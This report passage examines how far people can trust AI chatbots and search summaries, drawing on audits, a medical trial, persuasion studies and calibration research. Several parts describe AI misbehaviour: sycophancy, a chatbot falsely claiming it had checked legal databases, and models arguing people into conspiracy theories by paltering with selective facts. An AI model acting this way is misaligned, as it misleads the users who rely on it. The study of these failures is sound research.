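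Governments can do this too. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported one case. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported that in September the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders found AI chatbots giving users content from sanctioned Russian state outlets. A citation alone does not show that an answer repeats a falsehood, since a chatbot may quote a state outlet to report what a government claims.

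Chatbots used to avoid some errors by declining to answer. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In NewsGuard's tests on topics in the news, chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the web. NewsGuard blamed this change for an increase in false answers.

It is not clear that better models resist planted pages. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a wrong answer from a lookup tool influenced the models far more than a user's unsupported opinion did. A model is usually right to trust search results, but that trust also makes it easier to mislead with a planted page. A strong model might notice that only one site makes a claim, but not if every page the search returns repeats it.

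For ordinary searches, Google's AI Overviews seem to draw on fairly good sources. Xu and colleagues found that 14% of the overviews' links led to social media and similar sites, compared with half of the links on the first page of results. The overviews' sources scored higher on a standard measure of credibility than the first page as a whole, but slightly lower than its top three results, which people are most likely to read. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews cited more commercial sites, such as WebMD, and fewer academic and government sites than Google's top five results.

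### Free and paid versions

Large models cost more to run than small ones, so companies often give free users a smaller model or only limited use of the best one. A benchmark score for a company's strongest model may therefore be a poor measure of how accurate the answers are for most of its users.

Few studies have compared free and paid versions on everyday questions. The closest is the BBC's part of the news study, which used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in December 2024 and free ones in mid-2025. Despite this change, the overall share of answers with significant faults fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison can't show how the paid versions would have done in 2025. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, which is unsurprising because both its paid and free versions ran on GPT-4o.

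Sycophancy can differ greatly even between models of the same generation from the same company. In the sycophancy tests, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion almost four times as often as Claude Opus 5. Someone who read about Opus's results and then used Sonnet would expect it to resist mistakes far more than it does.

Search engine users usually can't choose the model. AI Overviews run on a version of Gemini that Google has customised for search, and they have to appear within moments for a very large number of searches. Gemini 4's low hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's test may therefore not apply to the summary Nadia sees when she types her question into Google.

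## What do people believe after consulting an AI?

The audits of chatbots and search summaries graded what the software wrote. Other researchers have measured what people believe or would do after using an AI, and compared them with people who used something else.

### A medical trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues published a large trial of this kind, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of a patient and asked them to respond as that patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

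Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on this list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses.

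Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. When people used the same models, fewer than 34.5% of responses in each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group's success rate would be about 47%.

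The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of responses were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. With 600 responses per group, the trial was too small to rule out a difference of a few points in either direction.

Bean and colleagues write in their online summary that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial's results on naming conditions support this. But the chatbots were neither better nor worse than the alternatives when people had to decide whether to stay at home or call an ambulance, and a patient's safety depends more on that decision.

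### Where the right answers were lost

The table tracks the relevant conditions from the models to the users' final answers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions that users named.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
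| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation, but users named one in less than 34.5% of their answers. The larger drop therefore came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. Command R+ mentioned one most often in conversation, but its users named one least often. The differences between the models were small.

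Some of the early loss came from what users left out of their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

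Two other participants were given the scenario about a bleed on the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. A patient may not know that the speed of onset matters, so the example also shows why doctors ask questions.

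The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In another, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

The later loss came from how users chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users did only slightly better than chance. Like the person who rejects half of a chatbot's answers at random, they were left with fewer true beliefs but almost the same share of false ones. The scoring also contributed to the loss, because wrong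 conditions carried no penalty and a longer list was more likely to include a correct one.

Looking for such losses without human participants would be cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Exam results were also a poor guide, since models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing exam questions about the same conditions when the people using them scored below 20% on the scenarios.

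### Newer models and better-informed users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. According to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the free versions of the two most popular chat assistants ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but were unsure whether people using them would do better too.

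A stronger model could improve results somewhat by asking about missing symptoms and making fewer wrong suggestions, which would leave users with an easier choice. But users might still reject the right suggestion. No trial seems to have repeated the full comparison with members of the public and models of this generation.

A smaller trial shows that people can gain a great deal from a language model in other circumstances. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports on 68 students, typically in their fourth year. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, the patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Of the students with a model, 85.3% diagnosed it correctly, and none of the others did.

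Medical students know which findings to mention and can judge whether a suggestion fits those findings, so they probably lose less at both stages. The choice of diseases may matter just as much. Bean and colleagues used mostly common conditions, which people may recognise or find easily on the NHS website, and noted that results might differ for rare ones. A chatbot can help much more when nobody in the control group can find the answer.

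Another way to avoid losing information is to let the chatbot lead the conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched each conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study, which Google's parent company funded, had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot made patients better informed.

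### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The participants in the medical trials started without an answer, but people also come to chatbots with existing beliefs, which are sometimes false. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether a chatbot can correct them, because many psychologists have thought that people believe these theories for reasons that facts don't affect, such as distrust of officials or loyalty to a group.

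In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged this view by having people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Their belief fell considerably, and the effect was much the same two months later. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers report two further experiments investigating why belief fell, one of them with the newer model GPT-5.2.

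In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 903 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One group then discussed their theories with GPT-5.2, which had instructions to argue against them. A control group chatted with GPT-5.2 about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then rated their statement again.

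Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the group that discussed the theory, and by only 1.4 points in the control group. Of those who started above 50, meaning they thought the theory more likely true than false, 23% ended below 50, compared with 1.5% in the control group. That is a large effect for one conversation, but most of these believers kept their belief and became less confident in it.

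The other experiment, with GPT-4 and 1,290 participants, varied the conversation to find out why it lowered people's confidence. In the standard version, confidence fell by 10.9 points. The drop was not detectably different when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, or when the model wrote half as much, but the groups were too small to reveal differences of less than about six points. When the model had to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

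People also changed their minds without trusting AI very much. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that even among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, confidence fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group. Most participants were apparently responding to the evidence and not simply deferring to the AI. With GPT-5.2, even a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of the full dialogue.

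Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The control groups can't test this, because a chat about cats and dogs shows only what happens when people see no evidence. A good article about the same theory might have worked nearly as well. The results also don't show what happens when a believer asks an ordinary chatbot for its opinion, since it has no instructions to argue back and may be sycophantic.

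### Talking people into them

An AI that changes minds with arguments might also lead people to believe falsehoods. The three researchers warned of this themselves, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Rand worked on the first study. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments on the question. Each of the 3,996 American participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

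The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the model raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered belief, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.8 points when arguing for one. It did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Sometimes it began by defending the theory and ended by arguing against it as it set out the facts.

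The remaining 4.8 points are a problem for judging a chatbot by the accuracy of its statements. Fact-checking software rated the truthful model's claims at 90 out of 100 when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 91 when it argued against one. An audit that checks claims one at a time, as the audits of Google's AI Overviews did, would give both sets of conversations nearly the same grade, even though the first set strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories and the second weakened it. The model could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering.

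A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, typically reversed the damage and left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2 also refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Someone who wants to spread one could use a different model, but an ordinary user of GPT-5.2 is at less risk than the GPT-4o results suggest.

### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

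In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Opinions about policy are often not simply true or false, so the results don't show how many false beliefs people formed. But the researchers also used a model with web search to rate 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and it rated 81% accurate.

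The researchers tried eight ways of instructing the models. Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This agrees with the conspiracy experiments, in which evidence also accounted for most of the change in belief.

Asking for more facts made some models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it raised the number of checkable claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Someone who believed 25 such claims would gain about 15 true beliefs and 10 false ones, compared with about 8 true and 2 false from believing 10 claims made in response to prompts that didn't ask for more facts.

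The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may be a side effect of producing many claims, since a model may run out of well-supported ones.

Ordinary updates can also make a model more persuasive but less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.5 points lower, so users had less reason to believe it.

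### What would people have used instead?

These models had instructions to change people's minds, but most people who ask a chatbot about politics just want information. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the UK about the week before the 2024 election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. They then compared chatbots with internet search in trials with 2,858 people.

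People in both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the gains were almost identical. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that this held for all four political issues tested, even when the chatbots were told to be more persuasive. So a model told to persuade can still leave people better informed, although Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a reason to worry about particular models and prompts.

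American research has found similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, and tested what they learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but about as much as Google users.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in three countries that compared a chatbot with a fixed text, a list of links and no help. Only the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and the gain was tiny. About 53% of the time, a randomly chosen chatbot user would do better than a randomly chosen person who got no help. The chatbot's lead over the fixed text was even smaller and could easily be due to chance. All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by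 about the same amount.

What such results mean depends on the comparison group. Chatbots make people better informed about politics than no help does, but they seem to make little difference compared with a search engine. In the medical trial, chatbot users chose the right care about 43% of the time, but people who mostly searched the web were no more successful, so the 43% figure doesn't show that chatbot users should have searched the web instead.

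Whether someone should ask a chatbot therefore depends on whether it would leave them with more true beliefs than the source they would otherwise use, which varies from person to person. A British patient with a common illness can turn to the NHS website, but some patients have no such website in their language. A student facing a rare disease may have no good alternative. A believer in a conspiracy theory may never look for evidence against it, so without an AI that argues back, they might never be corrected.

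*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an online survey of 297 people, of whom 98% had used search engines for health information and 21% had used chatbots. About half of the chatbot users had followed the advice they received, a lower share than among people who used search engines or health websites.

But people who search the web may now get AI answers too. Few searches produced AI summaries when Bean and colleagues collected their data. Xu and colleagues found that by spring 2026, Google showed AI Overviews for most trending searches phrased as questions. If researchers repeated the medical trial now and told a control group to search as usual, many people in that group would also read an AI answer. The trial would then largely compare one AI product with another, so it could not show how well people would do with websites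 alone.

A source can also be better than the alternatives without being reliable. In the medical trial, people chose the right care less than half the time whichever source they used. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which laypeople correctly judged how urgently a patient needed care in 47% to 62% of cases. If a chatbot raised someone's success rate from 43% to 48%, it would be worth using, but their belief about what to do would still be wrong more often than right. Conversely, a chatbot that is right about 95% of paintings could justify Nadia's belief about the Mona Lisa, even though she would do better with a museum catalogue that is right about 99%.

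## Can users tell correct answers from wrong ones?

A source that makes mistakes can still serve people well if they can tell which of its answers to doubt. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot for a hundred dates and it gets ten wrong. If she can spot those ten, she can look them up elsewhere and believe the rest. Otherwise she must either accept ten false dates or check all hundred. The medical trial was discouraging, since people choosing among a chatbot's suggestions did only slightly better than chance.

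Magnus lists five ways people commonly decide whether to believe a claim they find online. They consider who is making it, whether it reads like the work of someone who knows the subject, whether it is plausible, whether the source is right about things they already know, and whether other sources agree. Magnus argues that all five work badly on chatbots. The argument is based on the chatbots of 2023, and later evidence supports some parts of it better than others.

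### Authority

People trust established reference works and recognised experts because of their reputations. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have this kind of authority, because it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world they talk about. A language model trained on everything people write about chess might play a decent game, but it might also make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

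Magnus considers as a counterexample a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on records of the board game Othello. They found good evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also contains debates about the game's history and analyses of Shakespeare's Othello, any of which could influence its next move. That is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could never earn a reputation for accuracy. Many chatbots can now search databases, and the best model in Artificial Analysis's test gets only about one in eight answers wrong on questions chosen to be hard.

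Heersmink and colleagues start from Goldman's advice to laypeople faced with experts who disagree, which includes checking each expert's track record, biases and reputation among other experts. A model's exam results are a track record, but users will find them hard to apply to a particular question. The model's accuracy probably depends on how well its training text covers the subject, and companies don't disclose exactly what that text contains, so a user can't tell whether the model handles that subject well. Other experts also can't vouch for the model as they could for a thermometer, because nobody can fully explain why a particular prompt produces a particular response.

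### Fluent writing

A person who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the content of a subject together. Magnus points out that training a model breaks this link, because the model learns to write like an expert whether or not what it writes is true.

Heersmink and colleagues add that fluency discourages people from checking chatbots' answers. Chatbots are easy to use, their replies are easy to read, and they refer to themselves as "I". Users get absorbed in the conversation and stop thinking about the tool. They may also treat its replies as testimony. Some philosophers hold that we may believe any intelligible statement unless we have a reason to doubt it, while others require positive reasons, such as the speaker being articulate and consistent. A chatbot's false answer can seem to meet either standard. Heersmink and colleagues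 conclude that users find it hard to match their trust in chatbots to how reliable they are, because the chatbots' workings are hidden and their output is fluent.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well readers can judge an answer from its explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

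In comparisons of a correct answer with an incorrect one, the model's confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' confidence was higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models therefore contained useful information about their own errors that their explanations didn't convey. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

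A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, and the medium ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They succeeded 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

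The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Better models make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to think their mistakes are easier to recognise from the writing.

### Plausible content

People also reject claims that sound absurd, and may accept a plausible one if the speaker sincerely asserts it. Magnus thinks only the check for absurdity works with chatbots. For example, in 2023 ChatGPT 3.5 wrote that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows only the thesis's name can see that this is wrong. But a plausible answer might still be a guess, and Magnus says that a chatbot gives no warning when it is guessing.

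Even rejecting bad answers is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overruling it made them slightly less accurate.

Strasser, in *Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis*, argues that learners are especially vulnerable because they lack the expertise to check what they are told. Strasser mentions mushroom-picking guides, sold on Amazon and apparently written by AI, that described poisonous mushrooms as edible, a claim that would not have seemed absurd to a beginner.

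### Stated confidence

Magnus's complaint that chatbots don't distinguish guesses from assertions is weaker now, because users can ask a model how confident it is, and the answer can be informative. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 stated higher confidence for a correct SimpleQA answer than for an incorrect one 84% of the time.

Models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores them by the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect score is zero, and a model that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than if it had always stated 50%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so stated confidence is probably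 a worse guide for people whose free product runs on a small model. Newer models didn't always do better than older ones.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the kind of question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident they were before and after answering. Their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well on trivia but badly on logic problems. On the logic problems, Claude's average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 34 percentage points before it answered to 47 afterwards. It also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, succeeding 70% of the time instead of 77%. Writing out its reasoning apparently made it more confident without good reason.

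Users also can't directly compare the confidence that different models state. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had several models read values from pictures of charts and tables. Claude Fable 5 got 97% of the answers right and stated an average confidence of 89%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84% right and stated an average of 98%. Someone who chose between their answers by stated confidence would often have picked the less accurate model.

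*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the judgements of newer commercial models fit their stated confidence better than those of older ones. The models were judging whether a text was faithful to a source article, so the result may not carry over to answering factual questions.

### Testing a source on familiar ground

Someone who knows part of a subject can ask about that part first and, if the answers are right, trust the source on the rest. This is sensible with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the questioner's did.

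Magnus's example shows how the method can fail with a chatbot. When Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information. The thesis is related to a well-known argument about inductive risk, which concerns how the consequences of error should affect what scientists accept. When Magnus asked about inductive risk first, ChatGPT often answered well. When then asked how this related to the thesis, it produced several paragraphs, many of them badly wrong. Testing ChatGPT with the question about inductive risk gave false reassurance and made a false answer about the thesis more likely.

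The example is old, and a current chatbot could search for the papers. A more lasting problem is that when people test a chatbot on facts they already know, those facts tend to be widely known, and models usually do better on those. Nadia may test a chatbot with questions about Leonardo and then rely on its answers about her village priest.

A short test also proves little. A model that is right 74% of the time will answer ten questions in a row correctly about once in twenty attempts. Ten right answers are therefore good evidence that a model isn't very unreliable, but they can't show whether it is right 85% or 99% of the time.

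### Asking the same model again

The last of the five methods is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. He is too pessimistic about asking the same model repeatedly, at least when the model is making things up.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, studied wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. Asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for instance, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Their method has three steps. Software asks the model the same question ten times. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. Finally,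 it calculates how spread out the answers are:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If all ten replies to Nadia's question give 1503, the entropy is zero. If six give 1503, three give 1506 and one gives 1519, it is about 0.90. If all ten differ, it is about 2.30, and the software should warn her.

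Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a correct one about 79% of the time when entropy measured variation in meaning, but only 69% when it measured variation in wording. The software sometimes makes mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so a correct date looked doubtful.

The method can't detect an error the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training text. Later methods use finer measures of similarity or combine variation in meaning with the probabilities of individual tokens. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) proposes several such combinations but reports that hallucinations a model repeats with confidence are still hard to identify.

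Such errors can be very common on difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course had collected the answers, asking each question 50 times. A smaller test of Claude models used ten answers per question. The table shows how often the most common answer was wrong on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions.

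| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% of attempts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Compared with each model's overall error rate, GPT-4.1's consistent answers were wrong almost as often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were wrong about half as often. In both families, the larger model was more consistent, but its consistency was a weaker sign that an answer was correct.

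GPQA is a hard case for the method because it offers only four options. A model that is guessing can pick the same letter every time, whereas one that invents a birthday has 365 dates to choose from. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1's usual answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, so some of its consistency came from favoring certain positions. Repeating a question is most useful when the question has many possible wrong answers and the model isn't biased toward one of them.

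### Asking a different model

Checking an answer with another company's model can miss errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

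Ding's smaller test shows that a second model's agreement can add little information. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on at most 29 of the 46 questions (63%) and gave the same wrong answer to 10, so at least a third of the answers they agreed on were wrong. Sonnet alone was wrong on 37% of the questions, so someone who already had its answer would have learned almost nothing from GPT-4.1's agreement. Sonnet's agreement would have been more informative to someone who started with GPT-4.1's answer. The test had few questions, and its answer key may be wrong for some of them.

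Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, more than twice as many. The second model would still reject about half of the false claims that the first accepts.

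Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.36 using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. It is the average for pairs of models from the same family; the average for pairs from different families was 0.26. In the example, the lower correlation would reduce the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. In their tests of 15 openly available models, the benefit of mixing families was similarly small with one kind of classifier and absent with another. Choosing a more accurate second model therefore matters more than choosing one from a different company. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. A panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two, according to a 2026 finding by Kohli that Gorbett and colleagues cite.

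They also describe asking a model about both a claim and its opposite, a check that needs no second source. A model that agrees that 61 is less than 72, and also agrees that it is more, must be wrong about one of them. Across different tests, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It can't expose a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

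### Explanations, links and warnings

Products can also add information to help users judge an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 125 high school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The problems were hard enough that most participants had to rely on what they were shown.

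| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Only arguments on both sides led people to accept more correct answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although software had written that argument afterwards. Users' ratings may therefore be a poor guide to which explanations help them.

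Links to sources seem to help users more than explanations do. Palod and colleagues cite experiments by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links reduced reliance on wrong ones. *PaperTrail* (2026), reviewing the same work, adds that links also supported reliance on correct answers. The benefit in a real product depends on whether the linked pages are relevant to the claim, and audits of Google's summaries found that they often aren't.

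Warning people about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and they agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no warnings. Others saw an uncertainty score for each step of the argument, and they did fewer web searches and opened fewer links. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. People may have relied on the scores instead of checking, although a model's scores can be as mistaken as its answers.

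A simpler approach is to make the wording match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by selecting the cases in which an unsure model had sounded unsure or a confident model had sounded confident. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Heersmink and colleagues also recommend showing confidence and sources, but they expect reminders of a chatbot's limits to make it less pleasant to use by interrupting the conversation.

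### How many errors each signal catches

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 200. The best plan is to check the 200 most doubtful. The table shows the estimated number of wrong answers this would catch, based on how often each signal ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. The estimates assume that the doubt scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

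| How the user chooses what to check | Correct answer ranked above wrong one | Wrong answers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 20 |
| Own impression of the explanation (Steyvers and colleagues) | 60% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence after solving logic problems (*Beyond Calibration*) | 70% | 42 |
| Variation across ten answers (Farquhar and colleagues) | 79% | 56 |
| GPT-5's stated confidence on SimpleQA (Wu and colleagues) | 84% | 65 |

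The percentages come from different models and questions, so they don't show that stated confidence is generally better than repeated sampling, but they do show that both can be far more useful than a reader's impression. If the user decided which answers to check by her own impression, about 9% of the 800 she left unchecked would be wrong, barely below the original 10%. If she used either of the two best signals, 4% to 6% would be wrong.

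Ordinary users currently get little of this benefit. Nadia can ask a chatbot how confident it is, but she probably doesn't know whether her model's figures are reliable. To see how much its answers vary, she would have to ask her question in ten new conversations and compare the replies, which would take longer than looking up the Mona Lisa in a museum catalogue. A company could run both checks automatically and show a warning only when an answer seems doubtful, but the checks would miss wrong answers that the model gives confidently every time.

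## Could a correct AI answer too easily have been wrong?

Suppose Nadia's chatbot correctly dates the Mona Lisa to 1503 and she believes it without checking. Pritchard argues that she doesn't know the date, even if the chatbot is usually right. The argument has three premises:

1. Knowledge requires a safe belief, one that could not easily have been false.
2. A source can be right with a very high probability and still be one that could easily have been wrong.
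3. Generative AI is such a source. Most of its answers are true, but they could easily have been false.

If all three are true, people can't get knowledge simply by trusting generative AI.

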